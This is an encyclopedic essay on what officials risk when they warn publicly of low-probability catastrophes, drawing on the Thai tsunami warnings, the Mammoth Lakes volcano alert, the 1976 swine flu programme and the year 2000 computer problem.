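# What officials risk when they publicly acknowledge speculative catastrophic threats

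## How a warning can turn out, and who pays

Officials who speak publicly about unlikely disasters can lose a post or an election, and their agencies can lose money and public trust, sometimes even when they were right to speak. Officials here are all holders of public office, including elected politicians, ministers, appointed agency heads and career civil servants. A speculative catastrophic threat is a possible large-scale disaster whose probability is low or can't be estimated from past cases. Examples include a pandemic from a new influenza strain, an abrupt shift in the climate, an AI system that escapes human control and, in the 1990s, the possible failure of the world's computers when the date changed to 2000. Governments have repeatedly faced the problem of speaking about such threats since 1976, when the United States began a mass vaccination programme against a swine flu pandemic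 that never arrived. Smaller hazards such as volcanoes and tsunamis raise the same difficulty locally, and in those cases it is often easier to see who suffered for a warning and why.

### Acknowledging a threat and predicting it

Acknowledging a threat means saying that it could happen and, if anyone can tell, how likely it is, while predicting it means saying that it will happen. If officials warn of a tsunami and none arrives, only those who predicted it were wrong.

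*A world without warning* (The Star, 2014) describes two warnings by Smith Dharmasaroja (spellings vary), a Thai government meteorologist, in 1993 and 1998 that a very strong earthquake could send a tsunami onto Thailand's Andaman coast. Barta's *Wall Street Journal* report, *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role* (2005), quotes a much stronger statement from 1998: "I reaffirm that a tsunami is going to occur for sure." Smith had given no date, but villagers thought the wave was imminent and ran into the hills, causing traffic accidents on the way, and tourists checked out of their hotels. The tsunami came on 26 December 2004.

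People can hear even a careful acknowledgement of a threat as a prediction. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explains why in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004). Analysts define risk as magnitude multiplied by probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people equals the certain death of ten. Hardly anyone thinks that way. People who are already frightened or angry hear only how terrible the event would be, and apathetic people hear only how unlikely it is. An official who mentions a remote catastrophe therefore risks seeming to predict it to some listeners and to waste the time of others.

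Many officials conclude that they should not speculate at all. Sandman answers that risk means bad things that might happen, so nobody can discuss it without speculating, and that agencies routinely speculate in hurricane forecasts. He also thinks that candour about an unlikely event almost never causes real panic. The flight to the hills in 1998 isn't a counterexample, because an unqualified prediction set it off, and running uphill is sensible if you believe a wave is coming.

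### Career, electoral and institutional costs

The person who gives the warning may be dismissed, reassigned or ordered to stay away from the press. VOA's *Thai Meteorologist Returns to Oversee Tsunami Warning System* reports that critics accused Smith of scaring off tourists and harming business, and that he eventually had to retire. It is less clear how much he had left to lose, because Fox News' *Thai Predicted Tsunami, No One Listened* calls him the head of the meteorological department in 1998, while Barta describes him as a former head by then.

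Politicians can lose votes over a warning or face an opponent funded by donors who resent it. These effects are harder to trace, because voters seldom have a single reason. Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in Mono County, California, sits at the edge of Long Valley, a crater left by a huge volcanic eruption some 760,000 years ago. Earthquake swarms in the early 1980s raised fears of another eruption, and local officials arranged a second road out of town. In November 1983, county voters recalled two supervisors, Al Leydecker and Mike Jencks, before their terms ended. Geotripper (2022), a geologist's blog, cites Dick Thompson's book *Volcano Cowboys* for the claim that they lost their seats because of the road. Eastern Sierra Now's *A Narrative History of the Quest to Incorporate Mammoth Lakes* (2024), which draws on the local newspaper of the time, does not give this reason. Leydecker himself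 blamed large developers and contractors. The two explanations could both be true, since developers had a great deal to lose from talk of a volcano, but the link is a guess.

An agency that issues a warning may lose part of its budget or find that nobody believes its next one. In 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors volcanoes, issued a "notice" for the Mammoth Lakes area. This was the lowest of its three levels of hazard warning and called for little more than closer monitoring, an emergency kit and an evacuation plan. Residents learned of it from a newspaper headline and took it as a forecast of an eruption. According to Todd Balf's *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (Los Angeles Times, 2022), estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as half, restaurants put up signs telling geologists to stay away, and townspeople called the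 agency the United States Guessing Survey. One of them told David Hill, the scientist in charge of the monitoring, to watch what he said because somebody would put a bomb in his car.

By 1985 the USGS had scrapped the three levels and announced that no eruption immediately threatened the town. In the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*, Gary Flynn, the deputy mayor, readily admitted to a lobbying campaign. The agency's director, Dallas Peck, denied that the letters had swayed him and said that the old scheme, which came from weather forecasting, did not suit events that nobody can see coming. That reason is respectable, but the agency's leaders made the change without consulting the scientists studying the valley, one of whom observed that it came just as merchants and builders were complaining.

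In Thailand and in California, the people who turned on the scientists were losing money because of the warning itself, well before anyone could know whether it was sound. Some of the harm from a warning therefore comes immediately, whatever happens later. Flynn found a way for Mammoth Lakes to avoid this harm by preparing for an eruption without admitting that one was possible. The sign on the new road out of town read "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop", because he saw no reason to make visitors think about volcanoes and trusted sheriff's deputies to direct traffic there in an emergency.

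### The possible outcomes

An official can warn or stay silent, and the disaster can happen or not. Silence does the official no harm if the disaster doesn't happen, but it can be ruinous if it does. After the 2004 tsunami, Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, removed the head of the meteorological department for failing to issue a warning, according to a news report quoted by the political blog Daily Kos. The blogger said officials had feared for their jobs if a warning proved false. Sandman and Lanard added a note to *Fear of Fear* (2003) a few days after the disaster, attributing the silence to fear of causing panic. In Italy, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with manslaughter after a 2009 earthquake killed more than 300 people, arguing that they had not adequately warned the public when smaller tremors came first. The court sentenced them to six years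 in prison, but the scientists won their appeal.

An official's reputation can recover if the disaster they warned about happens. Within days of the tsunami, Thaksin brought Smith back as a vice minister, and Smith then oversaw the building of a national warning system.

An averted disaster looks the same from outside as a false alarm, which is a warning of a disaster that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. In both cases people see a warning, some expense, and then no disaster. Successful prevention therefore makes the original threat look exaggerated, a pattern called the preparedness paradox. Juliette Kayyem, who wrote a book on disaster preparedness, applied it to the year 2000 computer problem in KUNC's *The Devil Never Sleeps makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). In her view, people remember the repairs as an overreaction precisely because the repairs worked,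 and so "you never can win".

| The official | What happens | How it looks afterwards | Example | Effect on the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | No disaster was coming | False alarm | Mammoth Lakes, 1982 | Pays for a false alarm |
| Warns | Action averts a real disaster | False alarm | Year 2000 repairs, on Kayyem's account | Pays for a false alarm |
| Warns | Disaster comes anyway | Foresight | Smith's tsunami warnings | Vindication, perhaps years late |
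| Stays silent | No disaster comes | Nothing to see | None on record | None |
| Stays silent | Disaster comes | Negligence | Thailand's weather chief, 2004 | A share of the blame |

Terrorism alerts pose the same dilemma, and Fortune (2015) called them a "no-win situation". Officials who say they know of no specific threat look foolish if an attack follows, and those who issue a warning based on an anonymous tip also risk embarrassment.

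*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same kind. Politicians respond by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, leaving unpopular decisions to others, finding scapegoats and switching their support to popular alternatives. They will even give up control of decisions that might have earned them credit. A speculative threat is easy to keep off the agenda, since few people outside government are asking about it.

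In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found through survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because respondents thought they were better leaders. But the experiments concern crises that have already begun, and an official deciding whether to raise a remote possibility has no crisis to take charge of.

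### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the outcomes combine. Suppose the chance of disaster during an official's term is p = 1%, and a warning has a q = 50% chance of averting it. An apparent false alarm harms the official by F = 1, which is the unit for the other values. Vindication is worth V = 5. If disaster follows silence, the total blame is B = 10, but the official bears only a share s = 10% of it, and the rest is attributed to colleagues, predecessors and bad luck.

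An official who warns pays F whenever no disaster occurs, either because none was coming or because the warning worked, and collects V if it strikes anyway:

F[(1 − p) + pq] − Vp(1 − q) = 0.995 − 0.025 = 0.97

An official who stays silent pays only if disaster strikes:

pBs = 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.01

The official's expected loss from warning is 97 times the loss from staying silent. Neither calculation includes the harm to the public, so the result would be the same for a disaster that killed a hundred people and one that killed a hundred million. The figures also show the preparedness paradox. A warning that was sure to avert the disaster would give the official an expected loss of 1.00, while a useless one would give a loss of only 0.94, because the disaster might still happen and vindicate the official. With the other figures unchanged, a self-interested official would do better by warning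 only if the chance of disaster exceeded 25%.

Real officials consider more than the consequences for themselves, or Smith would have kept quiet. No one can yet put measured values into the formula, either. Analysts constantly invoke blame and credit, but *On credit and blame*, a research note in *Policy Sciences*, reports that neither concept is well understood.

### What an institution can change

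An institution can partly control three of the terms: the penalty for a false alarm (F), the blame for silence (B), and the share of that blame that reaches the responsible official (s). Changing only one of them has limited effect. If only F changed, it would have to fall to about 0.035 before the official's expected loss from warning matched the loss from silence. If the official bore all the blame instead of a tenth of it, the expected loss from silence would still be only 0.10, against 0.97 for warning. Lowering F to 0.1 and raising s to 100% together would make warning the better choice for the official, with an expected loss of about 0.07 against 0.10 for silence.

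The USGS later tried to lower F. In 1990 Hill, the scientist who had received the bomb threat, wrote *Development of Alert Criteria for Future Volcanic Unrest in Long Valley Caldera*, which set out in advance what kinds of unrest should prompt an alert. A revised scheme with five stages took effect that year. When more than a hundred earthquakes struck in one day, the agency declared the second stage, and its spokesman stressed that scientists did not think an eruption was imminent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Volcano Hazard Alert Issued in Mammoth Lakes Area* reported. Such criteria are a form of institutional cover, meaning a law, mandate, standing body or expert consensus that makes a warning the institution's duty instead of one person's risk. They also make Weaver's surrender of discretion useful, since a scientist who follows a published rule is less open to blame when the volcano stays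 quiet.

Explaining a false alarm also helps, up to a point. According to Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. But warnings about hazards with a high ratio of false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act early. Speculative threats are almost by definition this kind of hazard. If the chance of disaster is 1% each time, nearly every warning will look false, and an agency that warns often will use up the tolerance it gained by explaining.

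Raising the blame for silence is a cruder method. It suits an institution whose job is to warn, such as a weather service, because everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Sandman (1999) advised in *Talking about Worst Case Scenarios* that it is better for a community to complain that you worry too much than to blame you for ignoring a danger. That holds if the complaint is mild and the blame falls on whoever stayed silent, roughly the case of low F and high s above. But if the punishment is as heavy as a manslaughter charge, an expert who fears it may decline to advise a government at all. Balf writes in the Los Angeles Times that the Italian prosecution had a chilling effect on many scientists who try to forecast natural disasters.

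### What the record leaves out

All of this evidence comes from surviving cases, which are an unrepresentative sample. Officials who privately worried about a threat and kept quiet leave almost no trace unless the disaster comes. In the illustration, 99 of every 100 silent terms would pass without incident and leave historians nothing to find. Warnings that nobody noticed are lost in much the same way. Smith's 1993 warning was ignored, and the foreign press took up his story in 2005 only because the wave had come. If it had come fifty years later, he might have remained an obscure retired meteorologist with a reputation as a crank. Dramatic punishments and dramatic vindications are both likely to be over-represented, and nobody knows by how much. Case histories can therefore show how a warning harms an official, but not how often this happens.

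## 1976: the swine flu programme and the dismissal of the CDC director

David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the US government's public health agency in Atlanta, for eleven years, and lost the post after warning of a pandemic that never came. His case is unusually well documented because Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary who removed him in February 1977, also commissioned an inquiry from two Harvard professors, the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they tried to reconstruct each meeting from at least three participants' accounts, and they reprinted the memo with which Sencer started the programme.

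### From an Army camp to the White House

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with influenza. One of them, Private David Lewis, left his sickbed for a five-mile night march on 4 February, collapsed and died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but on 12 February CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in four men, including Lewis. People occasionally caught this virus from pigs, but the recruits had apparently caught it from one another. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had been infected, though doctors confirmed only thirteen cases of illness.

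Influenza specialists believed that a pandemic followed whenever the virus's surface proteins changed so much that existing antibodies no longer worked, and that this happened about once a decade. The last two pandemics had come in 1957 and 1968. The specialists also believed that a swine-type virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. But the swine-type virus had been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s, and antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918. No laboratory test could show how deadly the new strain was.

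CDC announced the discovery on 19 February. Its spokesman, Bruce Dull, left 1918 out of his prepared remarks and brought it up only when reporters asked questions, according to the chronology in Neustadt and Fineberg. The next day's New York Times carried a front-page story on the possible return of the 1918 virus, and NBC showed old photographs of people in masks. By July Dull was telling a public forum that parallels with 1918 were inappropriate.

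On 10 March CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met in Atlanta. Sencer's staff had already discussed the agency's position, which one of them remembered as "a no-win situation": a pandemic could wreck CDC, and if none came people would accuse it of crying wolf. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a figure at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

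Sencer went much further in his memo of 13 March. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He called the situation "go or no go" because manufacturers would soon lose their supplies of the eggs used to grow vaccine. One of his arguments against doing nothing was that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

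In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his former programme manager, Millar, maintained that CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with 1957 and 1968. They blamed a staff member in Washington for the comparison with 1918. The memo does not support their account, since it lists the 1918 pandemic, with its 450,000 American deaths, second among its facts and 1968 sixth.

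Within five days, as it passed up through the government, the acknowledgement of a possible threat became a prediction. On 15 March David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), told the budget director in a note that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had also merged two separate uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each outcome had a 2% chance, the low end of the advisers' range, and the two were independent, the chance of both was one in 2,500.

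President Gerald Ford's aides warned him that he could not win politically whatever he did. On 24 March he met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead with mass vaccination, and every hand went up. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who had private doubts. Nobody came, though one of those present later regretted keeping quiet. Ford went straight to the press room with Salk and Sabin and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". He acknowledged that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be", but he attached no conditions to his commitment to act.

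### Insurers, injections and paralysis

In April Merck's insurer gave notice that it would stop covering swine flu vaccine on 1 July, and the other manufacturers' insurers did the same. They feared the cost of defending huge numbers of lawsuits, including baseless ones, whether or not the vaccine caused harm. The manufacturers kept producing vaccine in bulk but would not bottle it. CDC had foreseen a version of this problem and in January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines. Sencer and Millar recall that the proposal came back with a handwritten note: "This is not a problem."

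Congress was reluctant to help drug and insurance companies until early August, when an unexplained pneumonia killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but Congress still passed a law directing all vaccine injury claims to the federal government, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Sencer and Millar thought the liability dispute had already led people to believe that something was wrong with the vaccine.

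Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after injections at the same clinic. Nine states stopped vaccinating while officials looked for a connection, but they found none. CDC's surveillance staff had expected coincidental deaths, and about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day. The agency had not warned the public beforehand, partly because it feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated. President Ford was vaccinated on television, most of the states resumed, and by mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice the previous record for a single influenza season.

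In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, after a swine flu injection. More reports followed, and CDC found that the syndrome was about eleven times as common among the vaccinated. The risk was still small, about one case in 105,000 vaccinations and one death in two million, which for 40 million people comes to some 380 cases and 20 deaths. But there was no swine flu to weigh against it. On 16 December the Assistant Secretary for Health, Theodore Cooper, suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed. By December 1978, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, people had filed more than 3,300 claims for about $3.2 billion. The government had paid eleven of them, for a total of about $36,600.

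The pandemic was a false alarm, not a disaster that vaccination averted. Surveillance around the world found no further human outbreak after Fort Dix, so the virus had stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine. Richard Krause, who backed the programme as head of the federal institute for infectious diseases, accepts this in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006). He cites a later estimate that each infected person at Fort Dix passed the virus to an average of only 1.1 or 1.2 others, which suggests that it would not have become a major epidemic. The preparedness paradox therefore can't explain the ridicule that followed.

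### What Neustadt and Fineberg thought went wrong

Neustadt and Fineberg found no party politics in the decision. They blamed overconfidence in thin evidence and, above all, how the question was put to the people who had to decide.

The people who had to decide never received a considered estimate of the chance of a pandemic. When Mathews asked Cooper's deputy how likely one was, the deputy answered "Unknown", and Mathews concluded that he had to act. Cooper and Sencer were proud of refusing to give numbers, since they thought it unscientific to put a figure on a judgement and feared that laymen would misread it. The refusal mattered most in July, when Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Cooper truthfully said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. With no earlier estimate to lower, his answer left out that most specialists by then thought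 the odds were falling week by week.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the advisers had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and had thought that a virus capable of causing one would have an 80% chance of appearing elsewhere by July. After four months without a case elsewhere, the chance would be (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. Ford would have heard that a pandemic was about a fifth as likely as it had been in March. Some of the scientists did estimate probabilities that year, but they did so as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper.

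Sencer's memo also left his superiors little room to refuse. It set a deadline two weeks away and contained four options, three of them written to be rejected. Anyone who turned it down risked seeing it in the newspapers, and one of Ford's advisers called it "a gun to our head". Mathews reasoned that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act. The wish to avoid blame therefore worked in favour of the warning. In the previous section's illustration, an official does better to stay silent because little of the blame for silence reaches any one person. Sencer's written warning changed that for everyone above him, because a refusal could be traced to a particular person and date. His colleagues doubted that he had planned this, and thought he had made the strongest case he could.

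The third fault was that Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it. Only the first was urgent, because of the eggs. He had a serious argument for combining them: a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, influenza develops in only a few days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics started. Some sceptical state officials replied that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, which might have been too slow. But the vaccine was not available until October, so deciding in September whether to use it would have caused no delay. By then seven months had passed without another outbreak.

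### Preset points for review

GAO monitored the programme from August 1976. In *The Swine Flu Program*, Ahart (1977) told a House subcommittee that GAO recommended setting key points for formally re-evaluating a programme when officials must make decisions based on very limited scientific evidence. Sencer replied that this was nothing new. Officials had reconsidered the programme in June after the first vaccine trials, in July before Ford pressed Congress on liability, and in December when they stopped it.

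He was right that they had met, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought that only the December review came close to what GAO had in mind. In June and July nobody had a written list of the original assumptions to check against events. The programme rested on many assumptions besides a pandemic, including that one dose per person would be enough, that private doctors would take part and that no liability law would be needed. Several of these had already failed by midsummer. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to state such assumptions publicly at the start and to answer a version of Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? Sencer could, for example, have proposed making the vaccine at once and starting injections automatically after a second outbreak of a stated size.

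Such a trigger resembles the published alert criteria that David Hill later wrote for the volcano at Long Valley. It would have protected Sencer whether he acted or held back, since nobody could have accused him of leaving vaccine in the refrigerator out of timidity. It would also have let Ford stop without appearing to retreat. Sencer and Millar came to agree with part of this, and wrote that a programme is harder to modify or end once it becomes a presidential initiative.

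### Was it right to err toward action?

HEW officials told GAO that it was better to gamble with money than with lives. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still held that overreacting is the better mistake when people could die, though they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate.

On the evidence available in March, a rough calculation supports the decision to vaccinate. Influenza killed more than 60,000 Americans in the 1957 pandemic. If a new pandemic killed 60,000 out of 213 million, and the vaccine protected 80% of those who took it, the middle of HEW's estimate, each vaccination would save about one life in 4,400 if the pandemic came. The vaccine killed about one in two million recipients. Vaccination would therefore save more people than it killed if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly one in 450, and even the lowest of the advisers' private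 estimates was nine times that. The calculation treats everyone as equally at risk, counts only deaths, and uses a figure for vaccine deaths that nobody had in March. By December, after ten months without an outbreak, the chance of a pandemic may well have been below the threshold.

But the calculation compares vaccinating with doing nothing, and leaves out Alexander's suggestion of making the vaccine and waiting. His plan would have kept most of the protection, with some delay, and nobody would have been paralysed. Sencer's maxim is a good reason for ordering the vaccine in March, but a much weaker one for injecting 40 million people in the autumn.

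The maxim also leaves out the damage to the credibility of later warnings. Fineberg told the radio programme On the Media that public health officials rightly give great weight to protecting people over their own reputations, but that long-term credibility matters too. The loss of credibility soon hurt CDC. When Califano asked Congress in 1978 for a modest programme of influenza vaccination for people at high risk, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

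### Ford and the voters

Ford lost the November 1976 election to Jimmy Carter, but there is no good evidence that swine flu lost him votes. Neustadt and Fineberg judged that the programme had not been much of a campaign issue, although Carter made a point of declining an injection at about the time Ford had his. This is an interpretation, not a measurement, but the timing supports it, because the Guillain-Barré reports and the suspension both came after the vote. Voters had already seen the Pittsburgh deaths and the quarrel with the insurers. CBS had also reported from the start that some doctors and public health officials thought the programme premature, and some of its journalists assumed a political motive. The stronger effect may have been that the election made people suspicious of the programme.

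### What Sencer lost his post for

At the end of January 1977, after consulting people outside it, Califano's department decided to replace Sencer. Its reasons were that he had run CDC for too long, that swine flu had made him less effective and that this was a good moment for a change. On 4 February the undersecretary, Hale Champion, told him privately that he would be replaced in due course. The news leaked on 7 February, during a televised meeting on whether to release some of the suspended vaccine. Reporters saw Califano take Sencer aside to talk, and that evening's news programmes presented the conversation as a dismissal on the spot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *David Sencer Former CDC director 86* (2011) still gives 7 February as the date of the firing.

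Sencer does not seem to have lost his job because of the warning alone. He announced the Fort Dix finding in February 1976 and stayed in the post for another year. Califano then replaced him with William Foege, who had taken part in CDC's first emergency meeting on the virus and in Sencer's staff discussion before the advisers met. Foege had not led the campaign for mass vaccination, but a secretary who wanted to punish CDC for raising the alarm would hardly have promoted him.

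The injuries alone are not a convincing explanation either. At the 7 February meeting, Sencer presented the case for releasing a combined vaccine, which protected against swine flu and the ordinary Victoria strain, to people at high risk. Califano accepted it the next day, despite the Guillain-Barré risk, and newspapers praised him. Califano could point to an actual outbreak of Victoria flu in a Florida nursing home, and he had a much smaller group to protect. He had also publicly put the question to a panel that included outsiders, so that he could tell reporters they had heard everything he had.

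New administrations did not automatically replace such officials either. Sencer had become director in 1966 under a Democratic president and kept the post when a Republican took office in 1969. Califano kept the head of the National Institutes of Health, while Cooper, the other public face of the programme, had to leave. Sencer's dismissal therefore depended on both the programme's reputation and a new secretary with no stake in defending it. Ford's officials had shared in every decision and could not easily have blamed him.

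Many of Sencer's colleagues thought his treatment unjust. Stobbe's Associated Press obituary, *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died* (2011), quotes the medical historian Howard Markel, who called Sencer "the scapegoat" and said he would rather have an official who overreacted than one who did too little. Sencer's main loss was the post itself. CDC's *Dr. David J. Sencer* records that he became a senior vice president of Becton Dickinson, a medical company, and in 1982 began four years as New York City's health commissioner, one of the country's most important public health posts.

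There he faced AIDS, and WNYC's *Former City Health Commissioner During First AIDS Outbreak Dies at 86* (2011) reports that advocates at first accused him of responding too slowly. Critics likewise called Krause too quick over swine flu and too slow over AIDS. Nobody has shown that either man's experience with swine flu slowed his response to AIDS. Sencer supported giving clean syringes to drug users when the idea was unpopular, so he had evidently not learned from 1976 to keep quiet. He returned to CDC as an adviser during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

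## The year 2000 computer problem

In 1996, politicians in Washington and London were hearing about a computer fault that anyone could look for, whereas in 1976 no laboratory could show President Ford how deadly the Fort Dix virus was. To save memory, early programmers had recorded only the last two digits of each year, so that 80 stood for 1980. A computer might read 00 as 1900 and get every calculation involving time wrong, including interest, pensions and expiry dates. The UK Government's official review, *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), describes a computer that in 1996 would not deliver a batch of tinned corned beef because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date.

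Most repairs were easy, but there were a great many. A large bank might run 50,000 programs, and a programmer who lengthened the date in one also had to change every program that exchanged data with it. Manufacturers had also put date-keeping microchips into lifts, fax machines, vehicles and factory equipment. Nobody knew how many of these "embedded" chips would malfunction.

### From a trade magazine to the White House

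Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, says he told his boss at IBM about the fault in 1978. The boss told him to relax, since somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. In 1993 de Jager wrote an article for the trade magazine Computerworld, whose editors titled it "Doomsday 2000". In it he wrote, "What we have delivered is a catastrophe." In an oral history that Columbia Engineering published two decades after the event, he describes a more modest aim. He wanted people to test their own systems and, if they found nothing, to write an article tearing him to shreds. He had tested his personal computer by setting its clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and switching it off. When he switched it on again ten minutes later, it gave the year as 1984.

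A company's managers could therefore test whether de Jager was right about their own machines without trusting him or estimating any probabilities. Ford's advisers had no such test. But nobody could test what would happen if thousands of systems failed in the same week, and most of the later dispute over the warnings is about that question.

In April 1996 a House subcommittee chaired by Stephen Horn held the first congressional hearing on the year 2000 problem, usually called "Y2K" in the United States. The same year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the possible effects and urged President Bill Clinton to appoint an aide to direct the federal work, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Clinton did not create such a post until February 1998, when he set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion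 and put John Koskinen in charge. Two months later the Senate formed its special committee, with Robert Bennett of Utah as chairman and Christopher Dodd of Connecticut as his deputy.

### Koskinen's project

Koskinen had spent 21 years rescuing troubled companies and three as a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending. He was on holiday in Morocco when Washington called about the job. He told Nextgov's *Koskinen vs. Y2K* in 1998 that most people would have refused it. Success looked unlikely that summer, when a House committee still expected 37% of federal agencies to miss the deadline, according to KQED's *20 Years Ago, Waiting for the Collapse of Civilization*.

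The work inside the government depended on published figures. From May 1997, when 21% of their most important systems were ready, the large agencies had to report their progress to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) every quarter. OMB reported 79% in February 1999 and 93% in its next report, and the figure reached 99.9% by December. Horn turned the agencies' progress into grades on a report card. The Department of Energy found that the grades got its senior managers' attention, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). A bad grade put some of the blame for inaction on a particular agency head years before anything failed.

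Companies were harder to influence, because the council couldn't give them orders and their lawyers told them to say nothing. A firm that called its product safe could be sued if it wasn't, and competitors who shared information risked breaking antitrust law. An earlier report from the U.S. Senate committee called the information that public companies had disclosed by March 1998 disappointingly sparse. Bennett introduced the bill that became the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998. It limited the liability of companies that made statements about their readiness in good faith, and eased antitrust concerns. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with small ones, and leaders of the electricity industry began regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits. The first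 law came more than fourteen months before the deadline, whereas Congress had settled liability for swine flu less than two months before vaccination began.

The fixed deadline did much to persuade people to act. Koskinen thought people procrastinate more easily over long-term problems, and de Jager said his task had been easier than that of climate campaigners because "mine had a specific date".

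Koskinen called the rest of the job "a high wire act". Too little concern would leave systems broken, and too much would send people to queue for petrol, water and food. His council assumed that the public would behave sensibly if given information it could trust. It publicised industry surveys, encouraged town meetings and ran a telephone line that took about 15,000 calls a month. Officials' language grew calmer as the date approached. Late in 1999 Clinton told reporters that he wanted people to remember the problem as a final headache of the old century and "not the first crisis of the 21st", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. Koskinen told Congress in November that the electricity grid, telephones, banks and main transport systems would come through, but that "not every system will be fixed", according to the International Information Programs' *Text* (1999). This careful wording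 meant that neither a few hundred small failures nor a quiet night would prove him wrong.

### Taskforce 2000 and Action 2000

Britain began with a much smaller effort. In 1996 Ian Taylor, the Conservative science minister, set up Taskforce 2000 with a government grant of £170,000 and the backing of two business associations, one of which represented the software industry. Taylor's personal crusade on the issue had already raised eyebrows among other ministers, according to Godsmark (1997), in *Funding crisis threatens Taskforce 2000*. By March 1997 the grant was about to run out, and nobody had budgeted for the next year.

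Robin Guenier, a former head of the government's computer agency, ran the taskforce from his cottage in Hertfordshire. In July 1997, after Labour had come to power, he asked for £450,000. Eight weeks later he had heard only a rumour of £100,000, and responsibility for the issue had passed from Margaret Beckett, the trade secretary, to one junior minister and then to another. Guenier took his complaint to The Independent. The resulting article, *Computer timebomb ticks under Labour* (Bevins, 1997), quoted him describing his operation as "one man and his cat". He called the problem "as important as Aids, global warming and BSE [mad cow disease] combined". He also said that about 40,000 businesses, with some six million employees, had not made an adequate start on repairs and risked failing.

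Guenier mostly acknowledged a threat rather than predicting a disaster. He said that ministers could still solve the problem, but that it would be devastating "if we get it wrong". The newspaper's introduction turned this into a warning that six million jobs could be at risk.

Guenier lost his government funding within months. That September, ministers set up a new body, Action 2000, under Don Cruickshank, then the telephone regulator. In a letter to the newspaper the following year, Guenier wrote that his funding "was terminated" after the article (Guenier, in *Millennium bug*). The trade publication Tech Monitor agreed that the government had effectively fired him for complaining. Beckett gave Parliament a different reason in a written answer, saying that the emphasis had to move from telling businesses about the problem to making sure they dealt with it (Hansard, 1997). Her department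 would pay what it had already committed, up to £350,000, and then stop.

According to the British review, ministers also wanted a body that small firms would see as independent of both the government and the computer industry, a reason that Beckett's answer did not mention. The taskforce did not qualify because one of its sponsors was a software trade association, whose members stood to earn money from the repairs. Its funding had also been in doubt under the previous government, before Guenier had caused any embarrassment. But on the day of his complaint the department said that he would receive more money, and three months later Beckett announced that the funding would end. The complaint probably hastened a change that ministers had other reasons to make.

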